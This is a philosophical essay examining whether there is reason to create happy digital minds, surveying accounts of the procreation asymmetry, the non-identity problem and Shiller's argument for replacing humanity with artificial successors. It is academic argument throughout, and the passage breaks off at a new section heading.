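The claim that we have reason not to create miserable minds needs further explanation, since a miserable mind also has no moral status before the laboratory runs it. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that our reasons to give people welfare are conditional on their existence. Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, explains why the exact form of this condition matters.

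Suppose that if the laboratory creates a mind, it then has a reason to make that mind's life worth living. This implies nothing about whether to create the mind. If the mind would suffer incurable pain, the laboratory may lack this reason even after creating it, because on some views nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.

Frick's version puts the whole conditional inside the reason. The laboratory has a reason, before it creates anything, to ensure that *if it creates a mind, that mind's life is worth living*. In logic, a statement of the form "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. So there is one way to violate this standard and two ways to meet it:

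| What the laboratory does | Does it create a mind? | Is that mind's life worth living? | Is the standard met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the mind at +100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves the hardware off | No | There is no such mind | Yes |
| Runs the mind at −100 | Yes | No | No |

If a mind's life is bound to be miserable, the laboratory can meet the standard only by not running it, and so has a reason not to. Running a happy mind and running no mind both meet the standard, so the standard gives no reason to prefer either. Frick adds a separate "selection requirement" for choices between two possible people.

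Aaron notes a gap in Frick's derivation. Frick shows why there is a reason not to create someone whose misery would be unalterable, but the asymmetry should also cover misery that is merely foreseeable. Suppose a company could give a mind a good life but foreseeably won't, because good conditions cost more. The company could meet the standard by running the mind and treating it well, so Frick needs a further step to show that the company has a reason not to run the mind at all.

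### Promises and justice

Frick supports this account by comparing creating people to making promises. You have reason not to make a promise you would break, but no reason to make one just because you would keep it. The reason to keep promises depends on having made them, so you can fully satisfy it by never making any. Frick holds that creating a person gives that person a claim to your concern, just as making a promise gives someone a claim on you.

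Frick finds the same pattern with justice, liberty, honesty and many other values. It would be absurd to create people only so that they could treat one another justly. If justice were something to promote, a perfectly just society would still fall short, since it could always add more people and treat them justly too.

Aaron argues that these comparisons, though appealing, don't support the asymmetry. Suppose you are going to bring a friend some cookies, and you could either promise to do so beforehand or just turn up with them. Usually the promise adds nothing good, so even someone who wants to promote everything valuable has no reason to make it. But breaking a promise often disappoints people and damages trust. We can explain the asymmetry about promises by giving kept promises a value of zero and broken ones a negative value. This explanation doesn't carry over to happy lives, because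 a happy life is good for the one who lives it.

The comparison also fails when making a promise would do some good. If your friend is having a terrible morning and only a promise of a visit with cookies would cheer them up, you have a reason to make the promise. A defender could reply that a happy life, though good for the one who lives it, adds nothing to the overall good. Aaron answers that this restates the asymmetry, and that promises give no evidence for it.

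Aaron argues that the example of justice does no better on several views of what justice is, though other views might still help defenders. If justice matters only because it makes lives go better, then creating people who will treat one another justly is simply a way of creating people with good lives, and calling that absurd repeats the intuition in dispute. If justice instead matters only within groups that cooperate, then even existing people have no reason of justice to form such a group, so defenders can't use justice to draw a contrast between existing and new people.

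Chappell has a harsher objection, which is that the comparison with promises is nihilistic about the value of humanity. The best we can do with a promise is avoid breaking it, and nothing is lost if nobody ever makes one. If people are like promises, their lives can at best avoid going badly, and nothing is lost in a universe without people. Frick can deny part of the charge, since he also argues in the dissertation that humanity's survival is morally important, though not because future people would be happy. But that argument gives no reason to create a single happy mind on idle hardware.

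### Whether the account assumes the asymmetry

Chappell also accuses Frick of conflating two questions. The first is whether we should value each individual separately or only the total to which they contribute. The second is whether something's value gives us reason to create it. Frick's complaint about interchangeable containers concerns only the first question. Someone can value each happy life separately, and regret losing it even if another equally happy life takes its place, yet still think that its value is a reason to create it. So the complaint doesn't support conditional reasons.

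Chappell then questions the step from "nobody is there to lament for" to "there is no reason". If the happy mind never exists, nobody's lack of happiness calls for regret. But if the miserable mind never exists, nobody's escape from misery calls for approval either, so by the same reasoning its misery would be no reason not to create it.

Frick replies that we can have reasons *against* an outcome on behalf of someone who would exist in it, even if that person never exists. The miserable mind would exist if the laboratory ran it, so its misery counts against running it. But the happy mind wouldn't exist if the laboratory left the hardware off, so it gives no reason against doing so. Chappell answers that if a mind's misery can count against the outcome in which it exists, its happiness can count in favor of that outcome. Frick's reply covers only reasons against outcomes, so it doesn't explain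 why there are no reasons of this kind in their favor.

Aaron makes the same point with a mirror image of Frick's standard. Suppose the laboratory has a reason to make it *false* that, if it creates a mind, that mind's life is not worth living. It can do this only by creating a mind with a life worth living. If both standards hold, the laboratory has a reason to create happy minds as well as a reason not to create miserable ones. Aaron asks why we should accept Frick's standard and reject its mirror image.

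A defender might answer that the mirror image isn't really conditional, because it amounts to "create a mind and give it a good life", which defenders deny we have reason to do. That is true, but Frick's standard amounts to "don't create a mind and give it a bad life", which everyone already accepts. Each standard contains half of the symmetrical view, and stating Frick's as a conditional doesn't justify leaving out its mirror image.

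Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, similarly conclude that the conditional standard doesn't help to explain the asymmetry satisfactorily. They grant that Frick's account is more plausible than earlier ones. They reconstruct it as deriving both halves of the asymmetry from the conditional standard and two plausible rules of inference. But they argue that it explains the asymmetry only by appealing to a further, unexplained asymmetry, which in effect reaffirms the original one.

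Frick shows that someone can hold both halves of the asymmetry without contradiction and state them as a single requirement. That is useful to people who already accept the asymmetry, but for someone who thinks the happy mind is worth running, it is a much weaker reason to accept the asymmetry.

### Counting only those who exist

Actualism is the view that only actual beings matter, meaning those who exist in the past, present or future. Defenders can use it to explain the asymmetry because the laboratory's choice determines which beings are actual. If the laboratory runs the miserable mind, that mind is actual and its misery matters. The happiness the other mind would have had doesn't matter if the laboratory never runs it, because that mind is then never actual.

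In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer follows Caspar Hare in distinguishing two versions of actualism. On *strong* actualism, we judge all the options by how they compare for the beings who exist given what we actually do. On *weak* actualism, we judge each option by how it compares for the beings who would exist if we chose it. Spencer also accepts comparativism, on which a happy mind is better off existing than never having existed.

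A serious flaw in strong actualism is that whether the laboratory may run the miserable mind depends on whether it does run it. If the laboratory leaves the mind off, the mind is not actual, so nobody who matters would have been worse off had the laboratory run it, and running it would have been permissible. But if the laboratory runs the mind, the mind is actual and its suffering counts, so the laboratory acts wrongly.

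The flaw is worse if the laboratory has to run one of two miserable minds. Strong actualism implies that whichever mind it runs, it should have run the other, because that would have been bad for no one who actually exists. Frick gives a case in which we can create either a person who would be in agony for 25 years or one who would be in agony for 50. If we create the person who suffers for 25 years, strong actualism implies that we should have created the other.

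Weak actualism avoids these results and fits the asymmetry, but Spencer thinks it is wrong about the happy mind. On Spencer's view, if that mind exists, leaving it off would have been wrong, because it would have been worse for the mind and better for no one. If the mind never exists, leaving it off was fine. This fits how we might feel afterwards, since we would be glad to have created the mind but would have nothing to regret if we hadn't.

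Spencer therefore proposes *stable* actualism. Where possible, a permissible option has to pass two tests. No alternative may be better for the beings who actually exist, and no alternative may be better for the beings who would exist if we chose that option. Running the miserable mind always fails the second test. The three versions compare as follows:

| What the laboratory does | Strong actualism | Weak actualism | Stable actualism |
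|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the mind at +100 | Leaving it off would have been wrong | Leaving it off would have been fine | Leaving it off would have been wrong |
| Leaves the mind at +100 off | Either choice was fine | Either choice was fine | Either choice was fine |
| Runs the mind at −100 | Running it was wrong | Running it was wrong | Running it was wrong |
| Leaves the mind at −100 off | Running it would have been fine | Running it would have been wrong | Running it would have been wrong |

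Spencer has a general argument for the second test, which might otherwise look ad hoc. A fact can't make a choice permissible if it would stop being true once you made that choice, because you could never use the permission. The only thing that seems to permit running the miserable mind is that it doesn't exist, and running it would change that. Beliefs work in a similar way. Your evidence may suggest that you would be a good politician, but you aren't entitled to believe it if believing it is strong evidence that you wouldn't be.

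A permission that exists only because you use it doesn't raise a similar problem. Suppose you could adopt either of two children and would benefit the second child slightly more. If parents may favor their own child, adopting the first can be permissible once you have adopted that child, even if it wouldn't have been permissible if you hadn't. Spencer thinks leaving the happy mind off is permissible in this way.

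John Broome finds it implausible that what we ought to do could depend on what we actually do. Krister Bykvist worries more specifically about deliberation, because the laboratory wants to know what it may do before it decides, but stable actualism makes the answer depend on the decision. Spencer replies that deliberation can still rule out every option that would be wrong if chosen. It rules out running the miserable mind, but it doesn't rule out either running or not running the happy one. The laboratory then just has to pick, as it would between two equally good options.

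That reply works for the laboratory, since it never has to act wrongly by its own standards. But if the laboratory must run either a mind at −100 or a different mind at −50, neither option passes the second test, and stable actualism does not settle what it should do. Spencer considers completing the theory either by saying that both choices are wrong or by minimizing regret, meaning the amount by which an option falls short for those who would exist if we chose it. Running the first mind has a regret of 100 and running the second a regret of 50, so on the latter approach the laboratory should run the second. Stable actualism also implies that if we create one of two possible happy minds, we were right to create that one, even if the other would have been much happier. Spencer accepts this as one drawback of caring only about what is better or worse for actual people.

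Stable actualism explains the asymmetry to people who already share that concern, and Spencer doesn't claim much more for it. A supporter of the total view can accept the ban on useless permissions and still say that the happy mind's welfare is a reason to run it.

### Losses that count only where their bearer exists

Melinda Roberts explains the asymmetry without excluding merely possible people. On her view, called variabilism, everyone matters equally, whether or not they ever exist. But a loss, meaning a missed opportunity for greater welfare, matters morally only if the one who suffers it exists in the outcome where they suffer it.

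With Roberts's assumption that never existing has a welfare level of zero, we can work out the losses:

| What happens | Best available welfare for the mind | Its loss | Does the loss count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mind that could have lived at +100 never runs | +100 | 100 | No |
| A mind runs at −100 | 0, by never running | 100 | Yes |
| A mind runs at +40 when it could have run at +80 | +80 | 40 | Yes |
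| A mind runs at +100, its best possible life | +100 | 0 | There is no loss |

The first two losses are the same size, but only the second counts. The third row shows that the laboratory can't excuse poor conditions by saying that the mind's life is still worth living. The fourth shows that variabilism doesn't lead to Benatar's conclusion. A blissful life with one unavoidable headache involves no loss, because we compare whole lives.

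Earl, following Frick, objects that variabilism is ad hoc. Roberts justifies counting a possible mind's loss when it exists, but not when it doesn't, only by appealing to the intuitions that make up the asymmetry. Rules that fit those intuitions are easy to invent. For example, Frick discusses a rule that counts everyone's misery but only the happiness of people who will exist whatever we do, which Ben Bradley describes but doesn't endorse. According to Aaron, some defenders, including Roberts, acknowledge that they lack independent evidence for the asymmetry.

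Variabilism also has trouble with mixed populations like Huemer's. Suppose flipping one switch would run a million minds at +100 and one mind at −100, and none of them could have a better life. Flipping it causes a loss that counts, to the miserable mind, while leaving it alone causes only losses that don't count. So if we want only to avoid losses that count, we should leave the switch alone, however many happy minds there are. Frick's standard raises the same problem, because a laboratory that flips the switch violates the standard for the miserable mind.

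Defenders could again reply that happiness makes up for misery without being a reason to create anyone. Jeff McMahan suggests a version of this reply, without ultimately endorsing it, in which happiness has "canceling weight" but no "reason-giving weight". Earl finds this ad hoc too, since there seems to be little reason to think happiness has one weight without the other, except that this saves the asymmetry.

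### Beginning and finishing a mind

Earl wants a defense that is "portable", meaning that philosophers with very different theories could accept it. Earl's defense relies on the fact that creating a person takes time.

In Earl's example, a doctor tells Anjali that any child she conceives in the next six months would have a miserable life. She conceives anyway, because she wants to experience discovering that she is pregnant, and ends the pregnancy in the first trimester as she had planned. She may have done something wrong, but nobody has lived a miserable life or faced a significant risk of one. Earl concludes that the reason not to create miserable people is a reason not to *finish* creating them. The happy half of the asymmetry, however, is the claim that a person's future happiness is no reason to *begin* creating them.

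An actualist can accept both claims of the asymmetry despite their apparent conflict with actualism. On many views, a miserable person already exists, and so is actual, by the time we could finish creating them. Nobody exists yet when we could begin creating a happy person.

Software makes this defense much less convincing. Earl considers an objection in which a scientist with only moments to live has a machine that combines a sperm and an egg, gestates the embryo and delivers a baby. Any child it produced would be miserable. When the scientist reaches for the switch, there is no one whose creation he would be finishing, so Earl's revised reason doesn't count against flipping it. Earl replies that the case is extremely improbable, and that we can criticize the scientist for other things, such as adding unnecessary suffering to the universe.

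The improbable case is the normal one for digital minds, because a laboratory may start a mind with a single command, with no stage like pregnancy during which it could stop. The other criticism is also risky for a defender of the asymmetry. If it is wrong to add unnecessary suffering to the universe even when there is not yet anyone to protect, we can ask why it isn't worthwhile in the same way to add happiness.

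Earl could say that the process of creating a digital mind begins earlier, when engineers finish the program and store it on a disk. Starting the program would then count as finishing a mind that someone has already begun to create, and there would be a strong reason not to start a miserable one. But Earl grants that consistency favors accepting a strong reason to finish creating people whose lives would be good. The laboratory would then also have a strong reason to run every happy program on its disks, which few defenders of the asymmetry would welcome.

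Even in the human case, the defense doesn't establish the asymmetry by itself. Earl acknowledges that the claim about happy people is true only if actualism is true, but doesn't argue for actualism.

### Desires that are easy to satisfy

Li, in *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, looks for support for the asymmetry outside the ethics of creation. In Li's example, Mary is considering whether to try a recreational drug. If she tries it, she will want it intensely every morning. If she couldn't afford it, that would be a reason not to try it. But suppose her dealer can guarantee a free supply for life. That hardly seems a reason to try it, even though her new desire would always be satisfied. Li concludes that we have reason not to acquire a desire just because it would be frustrated, but no reason to acquire one just because it would be satisfied.

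Li finds a similar pattern with beliefs. If a persuasive book about the weight of clouds is wrong, Jane has a reason not to read it, because she would end up with a false belief. But if she has no interest in clouds, the book's being right gives her no reason to read it. As with creation, there is reason to avoid adding something that would go badly but no reason to add something that would go well.

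Li explains all three patterns by combining actualism about value with a principle about reasons. The fact that an act would be worse once you had done it is a reason not to do it, but the fact that it would be better only once you had done it is not a reason to do it. On this view, unlike Spencer's, the laboratory's reasons don't depend on its choice. The happy mind's happiness never gives the laboratory a reason to run it, though everyone can be glad if the laboratory does.

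Li supports the principle by comparing a self-justifying act to money laundering. Li argues that an act shouldn't be able to create the reason that justifies it. It is harmless, however, for an act to create reasons against itself, just as it is safer to let a government agency limit its own activities than to let it authorize them. This argument is convincing only if the value of a happy life depends on that life being actual. Someone who rejects actualism will say that the laboratory doesn't create a reason by running the mind, because the reason is that the mind would be happy, which was already true before the laboratory ran it.

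Li's example of Mary bears more directly on minds with easily satisfied desires, such as the one that wants at least fourteen stars to exist. Suppose engineers could give an existing mind a thousand more such wishes, all already satisfied. On a simple desire theory, each wish would make the mind's life go better. If Li is right, that is no reason to add them, and there is also no reason to make the mind want its fourteen stars more intensely. We would then have no reason to use two of Shulman and Bostrom's routes to super-beneficiaries, easily satisfied preferences and strong preferences, even for minds that already exist.

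This goes further than Frick's account, on which we still have reasons to benefit anyone who exists. Li argues that Frick's explanation can't extend to desires, because a person may matter because they have rights or dignity, which a desire can't have. So if the intuition about Mary is correct, it needs a different explanation.

Aaron offers an explanation that is less helpful to the asymmetry. Giving someone an itch-like desire for you to scratch their nose, and then scratching it, probably does them no good. But if playing an instrument would be good for a child, you have a reason to awaken the child's desire to play. On this explanation, we have no reason to create pointless desires and satisfy them, because satisfying them isn't valuable. The example would then not be evidence about a mind that really was at +100.

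Li can accept the instrument case. There may be reasons to acquire a desire for knowledge or beauty, but they come from the value of those things, not from satisfying the desire. The two explanations therefore have many of the same practical implications. Engineers shouldn't build minds that long for things nobody will give them, and they gain little by building in wishes for trivial things that are already true.

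They differ over a mind whose life is good by any reasonable standard, and the comparison with desires is weakest in this case. Li sets pleasure aside by supposing that Mary's frustrated desire would cause her no displeasure. To support leaving a blissful mind uncreated, a defender would want a similar asymmetry about pleasure, on which we have no reason to gain a new capacity for enjoyment just because we would enjoy using it. That is hard to believe, because if engineers could let an existing mind enjoy music, with no downside for anyone, the enjoyment would be an excellent reason to do it.

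## Choosing which mind to create

A designer is about to build one mind and has two finished designs. The first would produce a mind with a welfare level of +60. The second would produce a different mind with a welfare level of +100, at the same cost and with the same effects on everyone else. Most people think the designer should choose the second.

It is hard to say what would be wrong with choosing the first. The mind at +60 would have a good life, and it couldn't have had a better one, because the other design would have produced someone else. The mind at +100 would never exist, so it couldn't complain either. Parfit named this the non-identity problem. Algander gives a human version in *Asymmetry and Non-Identity*. A couple can have a child now, Ann, whose life would be barely worth living, or wait and have a different child, Beth, whose life would be well worth living. It is difficult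 to explain why they ought to wait. The problem also arises for whole generations, since large policies change who comes to exist. Pummer illustrates this with a choice about carbon emissions.

Now suppose the designer could give the same mind a life at +60 or at +100. The life at +60 would be worse for that mind, which is an obvious reason against choosing it. Frick thinks the reasons in this case and in the choice between different minds are about equally strong, and Parfit thought there was no moral difference between the cases at all. If Parfit is right, the designer of a software mind doesn't have to work out which case applies, which is useful because it isn't clear how many settings a designer can change before the program becomes a different mind.

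### Permitting either mind

The total view favors creating the mind with welfare of 100 over the one with 60, but it also implies that the designer has a reason to create a happy mind rather than leave the hardware idle. Frick points out that theories such as actualism, which avoid that implication by counting only some people's welfare, fail in the choice between the two minds for the same reason. If we may ignore the welfare of a mind we never run, then after running the mind with 60 we may also ignore that the other would have been 40 happier.

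Some philosophers accept this and say that the designer may build either mind. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) cites eight who take such a position, including David Boonin. Risberg, in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, objects that Boonin's argument would also permit creating someone whose life is not worth living instead of a different person with a good life. By that argument, a designer could choose a mind at −10 over one at +100, which hardly anyone would accept.

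There is also a direct argument that the happier mind makes for a better outcome. It comes from the philosopher Tomi Francis, and Thornley presents it in a forum post under the initials EJT, *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (2024). One person already exists, and we can add one of two minds:

| Option | Existing person | First mind | Second mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +99 | +100 | Never exists |
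| 2 | +100 | +99 | Never exists |
| 3 | +99 | Never exists | +1 |

Options 1 and 2 are equally good, because they only swap two individuals' welfare levels. Option 2 is better than option 3, because the existing person is better off and the new mind is far happier. So option 1 is better than option 3, and these differ only in that option 1 adds a mind at +100 and option 3 adds a different mind at +1. Someone who rejects this conclusion would have to deny that option 2 is better than option 3, which is difficult, or claim that the swap makes a difference. Someone could also accept the ranking but deny that the designer has a duty to bring about the better outcome.

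### The selection requirement

The designer might also build nothing. Many people who hold the asymmetry also think that anyone who creates a mind should choose the better design. Together, these two beliefs give the following verdicts, assuming nothing else is at stake:

| What the designer can do | What the designer may do |
|---|---|
| Build +60 or nothing | Either |
| Build +100 or nothing | Either |
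| Build +60 or +100 | Only +100 |
| Build +60, +100 or nothing | +100 or nothing, but not +60 |

The first and last rows look odd together. When the only alternative is to build nothing, the designer may build the mind at +60. Once the second design is available, building the mind at +60 is wrong, but the designer may still build nothing. Yet the second design changes neither how good that mind's life would be nor the result of building nothing.

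Frick gets these verdicts by adding a "selection requirement" to his account of conditional reasons. If we are going to create someone, we have a reason to create a happier individual rather than a different, less happy one. Frick calls this reason merely contrastive because it favors one option over the other without favoring either over creating nobody. Reasons to help existing people also favor helping over doing nothing. If we can give one person a benefit of 60 or another a benefit of 100, we should give the larger benefit, but if only the smaller one were possible, we should give that.

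According to Frick, promises are similar. Suppose you could make a promise to one friend that you would keep almost perfectly, or the same kind of promise to another friend that you would keep perfectly. If you are going to make one of these promises, you have a reason to make the second, but you don't have to make either.

Frick's deeper justification is that whenever someone exists, we have reason to want their life to go as well as possible, even if it couldn't have gone better. A mind at +60 therefore leaves more to regret than a mind at +100. But because Frick sets no upper limit on how well a life can go, a mind at +100 also leaves something to regret, while a machine with no mind leaves nothing. Taken alone, this reasoning seems to favor building nothing. Frick avoids that result by comparing only the minds the designer might create, but much of what needed explaining is why the comparison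 should be restricted in this way.

Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, reaches the same verdicts differently. On this theory, we have reasons to prevent what is bad for individuals but none to promote what is good for them. One bad thing is unfulfilled potential, the extent to which a life falls short of what lives of its kind can be. A human who dies at 30 after a happy life leaves more potential unfulfilled than one who dies happy at 70, so we have a reason to create the second rather than the first. An empty machine has no unfulfilled potential, but Aaron holds that the good in a life can justify creating that life despite the bad, even though the good is not a reason to create it.

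Aaron measures a being's potential by its kind to account for cases such as a boy whose incurable disease limits him to the welfare of a contented dog. The boy seems unfortunate and the dog doesn't, although neither could have been better off. This measure works well enough for boys and dogs, but it is much less clear what kind a newly designed mind belongs to. The designer could describe the mind at +60 as a perfect example of a new kind whose welfare can't exceed +60, which might remove the reason to prefer the other design. Aaron acknowledges that merely possible kinds may require some further ethical idea, such as a being's dignity or proper purpose.

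### Can a third option make the difference?

Parfit wrote in 1984 that how two outcomes compare in goodness can't depend on whether a third outcome that won't happen was possible. Frick rejects this, partly because of cases that have nothing to do with creating people. In one, from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You could stop it by throwing a bystander, Peter, in front of it, which would paralyze him. Many people think this is wrong. But suppose you could also divert the trolley towards Peter, killing him, and that this would be permissible. If you would otherwise divert it, throwing him in front of it may become permissible, because paralysis is less bad for him than death. The option of killing Peter changes how paralyzing him compares with letting the five die.

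Aaron defends this kind of dependence with a closer parallel from Parfit. Suppose you can prevent a life of terrible suffering only by making a great personal sacrifice. You may make the sacrifice or refuse. If you then learn that the same sacrifice could prevent two such lives, you may still refuse, but it would be perverse to make the sacrifice and prevent only one. Refusing is like building nothing, preventing one life is like building the mind at +60, and preventing both is like building the mind at +100.

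This is good evidence that permissibility can depend on the available options. It is much weaker evidence that the designer may build nothing, because your permission to refuse comes from the large sacrifice required of you, and the designer doesn't have to make one.

Frick also lets the *ranking of outcomes* depend on which options are available, since he derives it from our reasons. This helps him resist an argument much like Huemer's from A to A+ to Z. When Z is available, the inequality in A+ is an avoidable injustice, which makes A+ worse than A. Otherwise, we could avoid the inequality only by not creating the worse-off people, so there is no injustice and A+ is no worse than A.

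Another argument from Francis challenges this kind of reply. A hundred people exist at +40. We could leave things as they are, raise the hundred people to +41 and add ten billion minds at +41, or leave the people at +40 and add the same ten billion minds at +100. The second option seems better than the first, since the existing people gain and the new minds have good lives. The third seems better than the second, since a hundred people lose 1 each and ten billion minds gain 59 each. So the third is better than the first, although it differs only in containing ten billion more happy minds.

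A defender of the asymmetry can say that the second option isn't better than the first when the third is available, because the second then treats the ten billion minds unjustly by leaving them worse off than they could have been. EJT finds this unconvincing. The minds at +41 would live good lives and be as well off as everyone else, so this hardly seems an injustice that should make us prefer a world without them.

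### Thornley's objections

In the chapter "The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance", Thornley examines two theories that explain the asymmetry through the complaints people could make. Both permit the designer to build either mind, and both have trouble when a further option would create two minds. Call the minds Lou and Max:

| Theory | First option | Second option | Third option |
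|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Horton's | Lou at +1 | Max at +100 | Lou and Max, both at +49 |
| Abelard Podgorski's | Lou at +100 | Lou at 0 and Max at +2 | Max at +1 |

On Horton's theory, we should act so that nobody can reasonably object. If we create both minds at +49, Max can object that he could have had +100. If we create Lou alone at +1, Lou can't reasonably object, because the only better option for Lou is creating both, and Max could object to that. So the theory permits creating Lou alone at +1 but forbids creating both at +49. Thornley calls this the problem of improvable-life avoidance, and illustrates it with a case in which Lou's two possible lives are the same except that the one at +1 ends in torture.

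Podgorski's theory has the opposite fault, impairable-life acceptance. If only the first two options are available, we must choose the first, because the second would reduce Lou's welfare from +100 to 0 and Max would have only +2. But on this theory, one option rules out another only if it defeats both that option and everything that option defeats. The second option defeats the third, because Max is slightly better off in the second. The first doesn't defeat the third, because nobody exists in both. So merely adding the third option, in which Max has a slightly worse life, stops the first from ruling out the second and permits us to choose the second.

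Thornley thinks every theory that permits either design faces a similar problem. Suppose we can create Lou at +1, Max at +100, or both at a low level such as +10. Creating both would be better for Lou than creating only Lou, and would give Max a good life too. But it would leave Max 90 worse off than creating only Max, for the sake of a mediocre life for Lou. If we must therefore create only Max, then adding the option of creating both has made it wrong to create only Lou, even though creating both is itself wrong. Thornley compares this to an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who was offered apple or blueberry pie and ordered apple. When the waiter returned to say there was also cherry, Morgenbesser replied that in that case he would have the blueberry.

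Frick's view avoids this problem. It favors Max over Lou from the start, and when the second design makes it wrong to build the mind at +60, the designer is permitted to choose that second design, so the dependence is milder than Morgenbesser's.

Thornley raises a different objection to views like Frick's, about choices made one after another. Suppose two levers are up. Pulling the left lever down runs a mind at +60, and pulling the right lever down stops a mind at +100 from being created. The designer sets the left lever first and the right one later. According to the asymmetry, each choice is optional, so it seems that the designer may pull both levers and end up with only the mind at +60. But if someone ties the levers together, the designer has to pull both or neither, which means choosing between the two minds, so pulling both is now wrong. It is hard to see why tying the levers together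 should make this difference.

A defender could say that pulling both levers is wrong even when they are separate. But then what a designer may do now depends on past choices. A designer who years ago ran a mind at +60 may now have to run one at +100. A designer who once declined to run a mind at +100 may be forbidden to run one at +60, however good its life would be. Thornley points out that, on this view, before advising a friend about having a child, we would have to ask about the children the friend could have had in the past.

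A commenter on *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* suggests that whether a choice is wrong depends on what people know when they make it. Suppose a man believes he has only one usable sperm sample, which will produce a child who is blind in one eye. He does nothing wrong by having the child. If the clinic then finds a better sample, he can reasonably say that one child is enough. But if he had known about both samples and wanted only one child, he would have been wrong to use the worse one. Thornley replies that if the man knew about both and used the worse one first, he would be required to have a second child, perhaps decades later.

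Lukas Gloor, commenting on EJT's post, doubts that we need a complete theory of what is best for possible people. Gloor thinks a few common-sense rules about parenthood may be enough, such as not choosing to have an unhappy child when having a happier one instead would require almost no sacrifice. These rules may be enough for families, but a laboratory might launch minds every day for years. The selection requirement is of little use to a laboratory without some way of telling which launches count as one choice.

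### Shiller's argument for replacing humanity

The two candidates could also be a human child and a digital mind. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once we can design artificial beings that would have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness. Shiller also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our failings. We grow old and ill, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly because evolution selected for traits that helped our ancestors survive rather than made them happy, but artificial beings needn't inherit these failings.

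The moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle: if we can make future generations much better off while giving up comparatively little ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller argues for it from a more widely accepted principle about harm, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice changes who they are. For example, we couldn't justify continuing to warm the planet for profit by pointing out that the people who suffer wouldn't have existed without our emissions.

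The principle about harm is hard to accept without also accepting the one about benefits. A policy that changes who will exist usually doesn't lower any particular person's welfare. The "harm" is that a worse-off group exists instead of a better-off one, so choosing the better-off group both avoids the "harm" and provides the "benefit". Shiller adds that most large policies have some bad effects on the far future. If only harms counted, we might have to reject policies that do far more good than harm.

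The argument also extends the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, on which prospective parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, the principle seems to favor the artificial child. Shiller prefers the Future Beneficence Principle because the advantages of replacement would continue for every later generation, which strengthens the reason to replace.

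Shiller claims that replacing ourselves with artificial successors would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but not that we would be obliged to do it. Humanity could dwindle over several generations without anyone having to die early, and the last humans would have their successors for company. The conclusion doesn't justify forcing anyone to do anything, and Shiller doesn't claim that anyone should stop people from having children.

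### What the argument needs

This argument applies even to someone who sees no reason to create happy minds. Suppose the next generation could consist of ten billion humans at +50 or ten billion digital minds at +100. If the selection requirement applies to generations as well as individuals, it favors the digital minds, without requiring that there be a next generation. Shiller deliberately leaves open whether we have reason to create many happy people or only to ensure that those who do exist are as well off as possible. The second kind of reason is enough for the argument.

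The asymmetry also permits creating nobody, which Shiller doesn't recommend. If we can have human children, create digital successors or leave the planet empty, the verdicts match the last row of the designer's table. We may create the successors or nobody, but we have a reason not to have human children, even though having them was acceptable before the technology arrived. That reason could be outweighed, because much more is at stake for living people than in the designer's case.

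On the total view, the case for replacement is much stronger if digital minds are super-beneficiaries that are cheap to run, because we could create more of them. Under the asymmetry, the additional minds add nothing to this case, and only the higher welfare of each mind counts.

The selection requirement also applies only if we must choose between humans and digital minds. Shiller assumes they compete for land, energy and raw materials. But a mind run on idle hardware uses nothing a human child needs, so people could have the child and run the mind, or do either without the other. A defender of the asymmetry can then treat these as two separate optional choices, like the untied levers. If resources are plentiful, the argument gives nobody a reason to stop having children.

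Aaron's theory suggests another way to avoid favoring digital minds over humans. Aaron sees no reason to create a flourishing human rather than a flourishing cat, although the human's life would be longer and richer, because each would be doing well for its kind. Similarly, a digital mind's richer life needn't be a reason to create it rather than a human. But there could still be reason to prefer digital minds, because human lives might fall further short of human potential than digital lives fall short of theirs.

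### Objections to replacement

The first of three objections Shiller considers is that our imperfections make our lives better, because achievements mean more when we might have failed. Shiller replies that artificial beings could have imperfections too, and that it would be remarkable luck if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. Nobody teaches their children to manage money badly so that financial stability will mean more to them later. This reply is strong if we assume that designers can choose whatever traits they like.

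We could also improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller expects it to be easier to design good lives from scratch than to repair bodies and brains that didn't evolve to be easy to fix, but this prediction could be wrong. Even perfected humans would need food and space. That gives someone who holds the asymmetry little reason to prefer digital minds, because if the perfected humans were as happy as the digital minds, the main advantage of minds that need fewer resources would be that we could create more of them.

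The third objection is that humans contribute to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial beings could be far more varied than we are, and that humanity has done great damage to natural diversity. It may also be unfair to create worse-off beings just to make the world more diverse. If the survival of our species matters, a few small human communities could preserve it, which may satisfy someone who values humanity only as one species among many.

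Many people who are attached to humanity want their families, languages and traditions to continue, and a token community wouldn't satisfy them. Shiller finds this attachment understandable but sees no strong justification for it, and compares it to biases in favor of one's own sex or race.

The comparison with racism is open to question, because racism wrongs people who exist, whereas if we never create the digital minds, nobody suffers from our preference for humans. But anyone who thinks the designer should build the mind at +100 can't rely on this objection, since choosing the mind at +60 wouldn't wrong anybody either.

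A stronger reply uses Shiller's own condition that the sacrifice we make must be comparatively small. Most of us don't think people should give up something they love whenever a better replacement is available, and the end of the human future could be a serious loss to people who have devoted their lives to it. Company in old age wouldn't make up for that. Shiller can answer that the benefits would continue for countless generations, so even a serious loss to us might be comparatively small. The strength of that answer depends on how much weight living people may give to their own attachments. Parents face the same question on a smaller scale if they want a child of their own but could have a happier one by using someone else's embryo.

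## When a new mind might turn out happy or miserable

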